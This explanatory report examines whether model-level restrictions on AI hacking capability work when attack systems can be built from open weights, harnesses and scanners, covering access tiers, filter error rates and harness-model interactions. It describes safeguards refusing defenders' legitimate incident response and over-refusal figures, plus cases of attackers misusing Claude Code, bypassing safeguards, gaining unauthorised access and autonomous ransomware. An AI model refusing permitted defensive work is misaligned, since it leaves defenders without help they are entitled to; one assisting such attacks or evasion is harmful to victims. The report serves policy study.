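# Restricting AI hacking capabilities at the model when they can be built from open parts

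## The parts of an AI hacking system and what it means to restrict one

An AI hacking system combines a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) with other software to find weaknesses in computers and use them to get in. Security firms run such systems with the computer owner's consent, which is called penetration testing, while criminals and intelligence services run them without consent. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how quickly these systems have improved. Common models in 2023 had little skill at hacking, but prototypes built on 2025 models matched junior penetration testers. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that one model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

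That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Its developer, Anthropic, has kept it out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. A model-level restriction is a rule or technical measure like this one that limits who may use a particular model or for what. Attackers can also get the same capability through composition, which means combining a model, other software and computing power, none of which would supply the capability alone. Several of these parts are free to download, so a restriction's effect depends heavily on which parts it covers.

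### Flaws, exploits and patches

A cinema's booking page might ask how many tickets a customer wants but fail to reject numbers below zero. Someone who orders minus two tickets then gets the price of two paid to their card. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets a person make the system do something its owner did not permit. The order for minus two tickets, or a small program that sends it, is an exploit. Until the company that wrote the booking software learns of the flaw, the flaw is a zero-day. No fix exists, and every cinema using the software is exposed. When the company finds out, it issues a patch, which here is a single line of code that rejects any number below one.

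After that, the flaw is a "known" or n-day vulnerability, the terms used in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Known flaws still do damage because each cinema has to install the patch, some will take months, and anyone who reads the patch can see where the flaw was. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. The NCSC wrote that attackers already needed only days to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, and it expected AI to shorten that time further.

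A tester at the software company and a thief could both look for the missing check by running the same search and asking the same model the same question, and they would get the same answer. Their actions would differ only afterwards, when the tester writes a patch and the thief orders minus two tickets. Security people call this dual use. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that efficient flaw-finding helps software developers and will also help malicious actors. Even an exploit doesn't prove bad intent, because penetration testers use flaws to show that they are real.

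In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one system found on its own 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had put into real software, and some that they had not, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*. Defenders could use such findings to fix software, and attackers could use them to break in. Attackers have the easier task after that, because they need only one unpatched machine, while defenders have to get the fix to all of them. Bengio and colleagues add that operators of critical systems hesitate to rely on AI tools for which no standard quality checks exist, a concern that does not hold attackers back. They also warn that a provider which refuses every hacking-related request will hamper defenders.

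### Who holds each part

| Part | Who controls it | Can anyone withdraw a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, while it keeps them; after publication, everyone with a copy | Not after publication |
| Hosting service | The company that runs the servers | Yes: it can close an account or switch the model off |
| Harness | Whoever wrote or downloaded it | Not once its author has shared it |
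| Conventional security tools | Vendors for paid tools, each user for free ones | A vendor can end a licence; free copies stay out |
| Computing power | The owner of the machines | A cloud company can end a rental; nobody can recall a machine the attacker owns |
| Human operator | The operator, within reach of the police or not | No: skill stays with the person |
| Target | Its owner | Nothing to withdraw, but the owner can remove the flaw |

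Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what a model has learned, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. A hosting service keeps the weights on its own machines, receives the user's text and returns the model's output. According to Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, this lets a developer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use and shut the system down after release. Anthropic used this last power after the US Commerce Department told it on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so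 it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The government lifted the order on 30 June. An order could not have disabled weights that people had already downloaded to their own machines.

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, also called a scaffold, gives it instructions, memory, tools and a loop in which to act. When the model writes a request to scan an address, the harness runs the scan and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task is done or the budget runs out. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) observe in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that anyone with the expertise can write and share a harness, and that no access gate prevents this. An old harness can also become more capable without further work by its author, because users can usually swap in a newer model. Happe and colleagues cite a prototype called cochise whose reported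 success rates were 16 to 25 times higher with the models of late 2025. This increase shows how much the model matters and how little control the harness's author has over what it will be able to do.

Security professionals have used conventional hacking tools for years. Nessus, for example, scans networks for known weaknesses, and Metasploit delivers ready-made exploits. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, has an entry for a campaign that combined conventional tools with AI. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted coding agent, to map the services inside their victims' networks. They also used open-source network scanners, password crackers and frameworks for breaking into databases. Anthropic reports in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it detected and disrupted the operation. It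 could cut off the attackers' access to Claude, but it could not stop them from using the scanners and password crackers.

Arguments about downloadable models tend to overlook the limit set by computing power. Anyone can download a large open model, but running it takes hardware. Happe and colleagues note that people who run models on their own machines are mostly limited to small ones, which are typically weaker than the closed models in the cloud. The same limit applies to malware. Researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs, so the provider can cripple it by suspending an account. Packing the model into the malware would avoid this, but Bengio and colleagues judge current models too large for that.

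Human operators are contributing less. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described people setting the strategy, dividing large operations into manageable tasks and stepping in when the AI went wrong. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that ran from start to finish without them. By July there was a report of one, an operation named JadePuffer, which Happe and colleagues describe as the first documented case of ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) in which a language model did all the work.

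The remaining part is the target, the only one the defender controls. Once the cinema has installed its patch, even the best model can't exploit the flaw by ordering minus two tickets.

### Open-weight, closed and open-source

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Zhang concedes that this two-way division is crude, since access ranges from models that never leave the company, through hosted ones, to full release of weights, data and code. The sharpest change comes when the weights become public, because the developer can then neither see how the model is used nor take it back. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people can use, alter and pass on such a model without limit.

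Most of the usual controls disappear when a model's weights are published, because they need a developer between the user and the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists three: identity checks on users, limits on what users may send and receive, and oversight of where the model runs. Safeguards trained into the model survive publication in principle, but users can remove them quickly and cheaply, according to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

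Open-source software is different from open-weight models, although people mix up the terms. Source code is text that programmers write and people can read line by line, while weights are numbers that a computer can run but nobody can read that way. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reserves "open-source" for models released with their code and full training data, whereas developers of open-weight models usually keep both secret. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, because the weights are enough to run the model. It matters more for the other parts of a hacking system, since many harnesses and scanners are open-source software in the ordinary sense.

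Developers can switch between publishing their models' weights and withholding them. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the newest model in Qwen, its widely downloaded open-weight family, without the weights, while Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward.

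### What "effective" can mean

People who disagree about whether a restriction works often have different goals in mind for it. The most ambitious goal is prevention, which means the capability never spreads beyond the users the developer has approved. A developer can come close to this with its own model by never publishing the weights, but it cannot control its rivals, and prevention fails once anyone releases a comparable open-weight model.

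A less ambitious aim is delay, which is useful only if someone uses the time to patch vulnerabilities. AISI acknowledges that nobody can undo a release, but still sees a use in halting downloads because that slows the spread. For closed models, the delay lasts until an open-weight model catches up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months for hacking skills.

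A restriction can also make the capability more expensive or harder to use without putting it out of reach. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of this from a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI. In the trial, 157 people attempted hacking exercises, half with AI models and half without. Half of those with AI met refusals at some point, and 40% of these needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals slowed participants down but fell far short of prevention.

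Finally, a restriction can keep the model's use visible to its developer. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It could then study what the account holders had been doing, and found that 67.3% had used its AI to write malware. Anthropic has a stake in showing that its monitoring works, and the figures cover only the people it caught. But no developer could collect even this much information about a model running on somebody's own machine, where, as Bengio and colleagues put it, attackers work "entirely offline and outside any oversight".

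These aims can conflict. A stricter restriction makes the attacker's work harder, but it may also lead him to switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

### Uplift denied

All four jobs depend on what the attacker would do instead. Uplift denied is what an attacker could do with the restricted model minus what the same attacker can do with the best available substitute. That substitute may be a similar model, a weaker model in a better harness, or a hired expert. Zhang describes a similar measure, marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds beyond what is already available, and warns that people often struggle to agree on the baseline. The dispute over the June export order is an example. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a way of bypassing safeguards that let a model find software flaws. Anthropic, which had a stake in the outcome, replied that other public models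 could find the same flaws without a bypass. Riegler and colleagues interpret the dispute as one about measurement, since the parties had no shared way to state how much capability had been gained or what to compare it with.

A January 2024 NCSC assessment sorted attackers by skill and resources, from novices, through organised criminals with skill but limited means, to highly capable states. An invented example shows how restricting a model affects these groups differently. Each attacker has a month to break into a hundred identical practice machines. A novice breaks into 30 with the restricted model and 2 with whatever else he can get, so the restriction denies him 28. A criminal group breaks into 60 with the restricted model and 45 with an open-weight model in a good harness, so it loses 15. A state service with a strong model of its own breaks into 80 either way, so it loses none.

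The order depends on what each attacker can use in place of the restricted model. If the state had no model of its own and its score without the restricted one fell to 50, it would lose the most of the three, because skilled people get more out of a good model. The novice's loss can also shrink. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on available models and sell the resulting tools "as a service", which would give the novice a much better substitute than he could build.

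Few real measurements exist. In the RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues, AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest of three attack exercises by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technically trained participants, which fits the idea that the unskilled have most to gain. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant, almost everyone failed the harder exercises with or without AI, and the models dated from 2025. The trial also compared people who had AI with people who had none, so its figures measure uplift. Measuring uplift denied would have required giving the comparison group the best model that anyone can download.

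Supporters of gating hold that it gives defenders time and keeps misuse where a provider can see it. Critics hold that it controls the wrong part, because an attacker's capability comes from the whole system, much of which is free to copy. Few critics want to end gating. Riegler and colleagues call access restriction "necessary but not sufficient". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits on downloads close only one route to misuse, and also looks to caps on computing power and to liability for foreseeable harm.

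## How a provider controls access to its model, and whom the control gets wrong

Every request to a closed model goes through its developer's service. Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, called this arrangement structured access in a 2022 chapter of that title. Until then people had mostly argued about whether a laboratory should publish its code and models or keep them to itself. Shevlane treated a model as a tool that people can use without holding a copy. The developer permits some uses, forbids others, and stops users from altering the model to get round the rules.

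Checking a request works best when the request shows what it is for. Dual-use requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" often don't, as OpenAI concedes in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), so providers also check who is asking. They can still admit an attacker or turn away a defender, and reducing one of these errors tends to make the other more common.

### What happens to a request

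Suppose a cinema chain hires a small security firm, whose tester finds that the booking page accepts negative numbers. She wants Claude to write a program that orders minus two tickets, because the managers won't believe her until they see the refund. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood in early December 2026, any customer can have Claude review code or patch known flaws. But her request is penetration testing, which the safeguards may block, so the firm has to apply for an exemption.

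Anthropic first checks identity. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant shows a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic then asks about purpose, and the firm describes its work and supplies evidence for it. A small firm without a recognised accreditation or a credited discovery needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent test report or client reference. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Because the cinema is a client, the firm also needs separate approval to use its access on systems other than its own.

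If the application succeeds, Anthropic gives the firm an access tier, which determines which safeguards it relaxes. Some safeguards stay in place for everybody. According to Cycode, a security vendor in the programme, Anthropic separates prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, from dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, and adjusts only the controls on dual-use work. The program that orders minus two tickets would count as dual-use.

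The tester's request then goes to the classifiers. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described these as separate AI systems that detect misuse and prevent the main model from responding. If they flag a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Providers also screen outputs, since an innocent-looking question can produce a dangerous answer. Developers also train the main model to refuse plainly malicious requests; OpenAI gives stealing credentials as an example.

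Monitoring continues after the model answers. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly because some attacks consist of many requests that look harmless individually. Under the verification programme, staff can by default review what the automatic systems flag. If they find a violation, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw the firm's access "at any time in our sole discretion", but it can't remove the program the tester has already saved on her laptop.

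### Deciding how many defenders to admit

Structured access is a method for holding a capability back, and it leaves open who should get the capability. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, answers with differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller access than other users get. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* sets out three approaches, which grow stricter as the capability grows more dangerous:

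- **Promote access.** For lower-risk capabilities, the developer opens access widely and encourages important defenders to take them up.
- **Manage access.** For medium-risk capabilities, it controls distribution and puts chosen defenders at the front of the queue.
- **Deny by default.** For capabilities on the level of a state's hackers, it admits a few selected defenders and nobody else.

Even the strictest approach gives some defenders access. To choose among the three approaches, a developer assesses what the model can do, including what others could get it to do with further training or a better harness. It then sets a goal, such as fixing flaws in widely used software, and grades the defenders who might help. IAPS grades them on how much others depend on them and how securely they can use the model.

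A regional hospital may do well on the first measure and badly on the second. IAPS itself says that utilities, hospitals and government agencies may fall behind because they lack money and expertise, and it asks governments to help them with grants, training and direct security services. Without that help, a developer that follows the scheme will tend to admit organisations that were already fairly well defended.

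### Anthropic: one model under two levels of safeguards

Anthropic began near the strict end. It launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and would share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

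In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including more from the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic favoured organisations that many people depend on. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, roughly a thousand times as many as it had admitted.

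A week later Anthropic began selling the capability more widely without giving every customer full access. It released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cyber safeguards lifted. The price fell to $10 and $50 per million tokens. In Anthropic's own tests, with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests outright, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on offensive tasks. Anthropic did not try to evade the safeguards in those tests, so they measure how the classifiers treat someone who asks openly.

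Anthropic has kept the same arrangement for a later model. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in late November, describes another pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that share one underlying model, with Mythos now priced at $8 and $40. The process for getting access to the less restricted version has changed more. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its verification programme with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest. The table gives the terms Anthropic stated in early December.

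| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
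| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None; every review involves the US government |

Several of these terms are newer than the tiers. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision within seven business days for every tier and did not yet accept applications for products that customers would use themselves. By December, Anthropic was considering such products if they did defensive work, kept data for monitoring, and gave customers no way to instruct the model or read its raw output. The tester from the example would need Red Team Access, which a bug hunter working alone cannot get.

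### OpenAI: more people, and models trained for the purpose

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, initially for individuals, who get fewer refusals in security work once they verify their identity. By April, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI was widening the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to perform extra tasks such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. Anthropic's two-name arrangement instead relaxes the safeguards around a model. Because GPT-5.4-Cyber was more permissive, OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

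In May these arrangements became part of a larger programme called Daybreak. In mid-2026 OpenAI described three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 handled code review and patching. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards for work such as malware analysis, and GPT-5.5-Cyber was for authorised attacks. Signing a contract or buying a product did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, and approved users could not resell their access or build it into products for customers.

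OpenAI later added two tiers to Daybreak, Blue and Red. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* explains that Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, with adjusted safeguards, while Red provides specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* describes Blue as the intended starting point for most defenders. OpenAI split access again when it released GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Anthropic lists a model called "GPT-6 Cyber" in a comparison table, which suggests that OpenAI is still making specialised cyber variants.

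Under the IAPS scheme, the two companies started with different approaches that have since become more similar. Glasswing was close to "deny by default", while OpenAI's identity checks for individuals were "managed access" from the beginning. By the end of 2026 both companies offered a general model with safeguards, a middle level of access for verified defenders, and a narrow top level for people who attack systems with permission.

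### Attackers on the inside

Soon after Glasswing began, people outside it were using its model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating how a group of users had gained "unauthorised access" to the model "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to The Week's *AI arms race*. The Week reports no attack made with the model. But identity checks do little to stop someone who gets in through a company that already has access, and every organisation admitted brings its own employees, contractors and suppliers.

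Anthropic's current rules address that weakness, though the incident may not have prompted them. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and logins that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords). Organisations must also replace access keys, the codes one program uses to log in to another, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access no longer permits long-lived keys. These rules make a stolen login less useful, but Anthropic asks organisations to attest to the controls, so it depends on how reliable each organisation's attestation is.

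An approved organisation may also pose a risk itself. Anthropic explained in October that it weighs the risk that a government could compel a member to hand over access, and that it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It doesn't say how often it has refused access on these grounds.

Instead of applying for access, other attackers use an ordinary account, as the spies in the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude Code, and try to get past the safeguards. Outside testers had found no general way round Fable 5's safeguards by its launch, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic says complete prevention is probably impossible. It aims to make any bypass take enough time and resources that it can detect the attempt before anyone uses the method at scale.

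That reply is reasonable if the provider can see how its model is being used, and both companies have made their services less convenient for customers to ensure that they can. OpenAI warns that its more permissive models may not be available to customers who want no data retained, especially on other companies' platforms, where it can see less of who is using the model and why. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its verification programme but exempts some organisations. Retention also burdens honest users, because a security team's requests can contain details of its employer's unpatched flaws, which the team must be willing to leave with the provider for a month.

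### Defenders on the outside

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff wanted to work out what the agents had done. CBS News reports that safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, blocked the reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works) because they misclassified it as an attempted exploit. The company turned to open-weight models, which it could run without anyone's permission.

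Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had reasons to like this outcome, but the mistake is easy to understand. An investigator has to show the model the attacker's code and ask what it does, and an attacker improving the same code would send much the same text. Safeguards are therefore most likely to refuse a defender by mistake during a breach, when the defender has the least time to deal with a refusal.

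Anthropic has responded to such complaints by having Opus 4.8 answer requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. It tuned the safeguards to be cautious and admitted that they would catch harmless requests, but argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than none. That may be true for a programmer whose question happens to mention passwords. It was less useful to Hugging Face because, according to CBS News, both Opus and Fable were among the models that blocked its work.

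Verification is the better answer. Defense Access explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, and a company that enrols before a breach should meet fewer blocks. One that applies on the day of the breach will wait two days if Anthropic meets its target. Anthropic warns that even approved members may find permitted work blocked while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI also tells approved users that some refusals will remain, and asks them to send support staff the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

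In a letter that July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued more broadly that defenders need models comparable to those of their attackers, and urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied days later that he doubted open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it at least as likely that open weights make them harder to develop. His reply is about making models safe, and doesn't help a company when the closed models it relies on stop answering in the middle of an investigation.

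### How often it happens

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure doesn't show how often they block legitimate security work. The company has an interest in a low number, and this one includes sessions that have nothing to do with security. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt all of it and the total could still be under 5%. A useful figure would be the share of requests the safeguards stopped among those from people known to be doing legitimate security work.

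Descriptions of that share differ. OpenAI says its default model is good at code review, patching and general defence, while SiliconANGLE writes that the filters on OpenAI's commercially available models block most cybersecurity prompts. Both could be right if people ask for code review without mentioning security, but neither statement is a measurement. Anthropic's test of Fable 5 on offensive tasks, in which the classifiers stopped all progress, comes closer to one. Authorised penetration testers perform many of the same tasks as attackers, so an unverified tester could expect to fail at those tasks almost every time.

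Even a much more accurate filter would block many defenders, because defenders far outnumber attackers. In an example with invented numbers, a provider receives 100,000 security-related requests in a week, 99,000 from defenders and 1,000 from attackers. Its filter judges 95% of each group correctly.

| Invented example | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| From defenders | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
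| From attackers | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

The filter blocks 5,900 requests, and 4,950 of these, or 84%, come from defenders. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that come from attackers, *d* the share of attackers' requests that the filter catches and *f* the share of defenders' requests that it blocks by mistake, then

defenders' share of blocked requests = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

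If attackers send 1% of requests and the filter blocks 95% of those, most blocked requests come from attackers only when *f*, the share of defenders' requests blocked by mistake, is below about 0.96%. This is one reason it is hard to make cyber safeguards both strong and precise, which Anthropic calls a major challenge.

Verifying defenders can reduce wrongful refusals but let more malicious requests through. Suppose the provider verifies the defenders who send 80% of the legitimate requests and exempts them from the filter. The filter still checks the other 19,800 legitimate requests and wrongly blocks 990 of them, 80% fewer than before. Suppose also that attackers get hold of verified accounts and send 100 of their 1,000 requests from those accounts. All 100 get through, as do 45 of the remaining 900, for a total of 145, nearly three times the earlier 50.

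Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does, not just on how many requests are misjudged. A developer who has to rephrase a question loses a few minutes. A hospital that cannot analyse malware during an attack may suffer much more, as may the victims of one malicious request that succeeds. Real attackers also rephrase and try again, so a filter that catches 95% of single requests will stop a smaller share of persistent attackers. The tiers are meant to account for this. Defense Access, which opens the less dangerous work, has a light check and no default limit on users. Access to work that could do the most harm in the wrong hands requires stricter checks and is limited to fewer users.

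### Who can afford to be trusted

Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer and security chief of Aisle, a security company with a stake in the matter, thinks the gate mostly hurts the people it is meant to protect. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first presents the best case for the gate. A capable model lets anyone draw on years of expertise, so restricting access limits how many people can mount a sophisticated attack. The gate won't hinder elite state hackers, but less skilled attackers will face delay and expense, and she accepts that this could buy time.

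Her objection starts with the dual use of hacking knowledge. A security team can't judge how serious a flaw is without understanding the attack. Defenders are also short of time, staff and tools, and need budget approval before they can buy anything. Attackers seldom have these problems, so making access harder for everybody hurts defenders more. Large companies can make up the loss by hiring people, but small companies and town councils can't, and an AI model might have done the work of some of the specialists they can't afford.

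Baloo points to two earlier attempts to control security technology. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption, which in her view mainly delayed defenders. In 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, added software for breaking into computers to their list. Happe and colleagues describe how such rules hindered ordinary research, including sharing vulnerabilities across borders and international schemes that pay people to report flaws. After protests from researchers and large vendors between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to adopt the text as written, and its scope was narrowed to allow for harmless security work.

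The comparison is limited because an export rule applies to a whole class of software, and a researcher who falls under it needs a lawyer or a licence, while a provider can review one applicant and relax the safeguards for her within days. Still, the Wassenaar case shows how long a badly written rule can last even when nearly everyone in the field objects, and outsiders have less say in a private company's access policy than in a treaty.

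The providers have responded to the charge of favouring the strong mostly by giving more people access. OpenAI says that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria and automated checks instead of case-by-case decisions. It has committed $10 million in API credits (free use of its models) for defensive work, and reports that its free security scanning has reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic now accepts independent researchers and volunteer maintainers for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan. It has also added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, its product for scanning code, and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

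Both companies also let small organisations benefit without applying. In OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, vetted security firms build the models into limited products or use them on a customer's behalf. Anthropic has a similar route for managed services. A council that would never pass a Red Team review can therefore hire a firm that has passed one, but it has to pay the firm, so part of Baloo's complaint about budgets still applies.

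Glasswing's original logic offers a stronger defence. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, the council gets the fix in its next update without needing an AI model. Starting with the organisations whose software everyone uses may therefore protect more small organisations than giving the small ones access directly. But this only helps with flaws in shared software. The council still needs a person or a tool to check its own systems for problems such as a badly configured server or flaws in a program that a local contractor wrote ten years ago.

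Providers will keep their new influence even if they admit many more people. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that advantage in security used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access can do work that an equally skilled firm still waiting for approval cannot, and an AI company decides which firms get access. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with private- and public-sector members might eventually run large projects of this kind. As of December 2026, Anthropic still made these decisions itself, with the US government involved in reviews for the top tier, and a rejected applicant could reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

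Baloo adds that defenders who do get access now depend on a handful of suppliers. The June export order made Anthropic switch off two models for every customer, including approved defenders. She advises security chiefs to use both closed and open-weight models, and to assume that their attackers have capable models too.

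## How open parts are assembled into a working attack system

An attacker refused by every provider can still download a model, a harness and a set of scanners. How much he can do with them depends on how far a good harness makes up for a weaker model. Critics of gating think it makes up most of the difference, while supporters think the strongest models perform better in any harness. The evidence so far favours the critics on finding flaws and the supporters on turning flaws into working exploits.

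### What a harness does for a model

Suppose the attacker has a copy of the cinema's booking software, a hundred thousand lines of code, and tells a model to find a flaw in it. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. sysdesign-wiki quotes an estimate by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, that one session can usefully cover "maybe a tenth of a percent" of code that size before the model runs out of room and may lose earlier findings.

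A harness gets round this by dividing the work. One copy of the model lists the places in the software where customers enter data. Each of the other copies investigates one question about one of those places, such as whether the ticket count can fall below zero. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system in which a planner creates a specialist for each class of flaw, and reports that this system outperformed single agents. Cloudflare argues that security analysis needs hundreds of separate investigations that persist from one run to the next, and that no prompt can organise them.

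The harness also lets the model test suspected flaws. The model can order minus two tickets on a test copy of the software, and if the program rejects the order, the model reads the error message and tries something else. The harness records what has been tried so that the next copy of the model doesn't repeat it. In IronCurtain, a research prototype described in APNIC's *Finding Zero Days with Any Model* (2026), one agent reads a journal of everything tried so far and decides which specialist agent to run next.

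Retrying can make an unreliable model useful. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Retrying doesn't help if *p* is zero. Attackers also benefit only if they can tell successes from failures, and models are poor at judging their own work. *Ulysses* (2026), a harness for attacking web applications, therefore counts an exploit as real only when it observes the exploit's effect.

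### Separating the model's share from the harness's

C(*m*, *h*) is the share of a fixed set of tasks that model *m* completes in harness *h* on a fixed budget. A single score can't separate the model's contribution from the harness's, but testing two models in two harnesses can. In this invented example, each task is to find the one flaw in one of 100 programs, so the scores are percentages.

| Invented example | Plain harness | Elaborate harness |
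|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 30 |
| Strong model | 40 | 80 |

Starting from the weak model in the plain harness, switching to the strong model adds 30 and switching to the elaborate harness adds 20. If those gains simply added up, making both changes would give 60. The actual score is 80, and the extra 20 is the interaction:

C(strong, elaborate) − C(strong, plain) − C(weak, elaborate) + C(weak, plain) = 80 − 40 − 30 + 10 = 20.

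The interaction changes how much an attacker with a good harness loses when a restriction denies him the strong model. In this example his score falls from 80 to 30, a loss of 50 points, while a test in the plain harness would have suggested a loss of 30. If the weak model instead scored 70 in the elaborate harness, the interaction would be −20 and he would lose only 10 points. The interaction is positive when a good harness makes the strong model more valuable, and negative when the harness partly makes up for a weaker model. Critics who say that attackers can build around a restriction are, in effect, assuming a negative interaction.

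Few published security tests fill all four cells, although doing so isn't hard. Terminal-Bench, a family of tests in which AI agents do general computer work, ran each of three models in the same two harnesses just to screen out easy tasks for its *Harbor Index*.

### Semgrep's comparison

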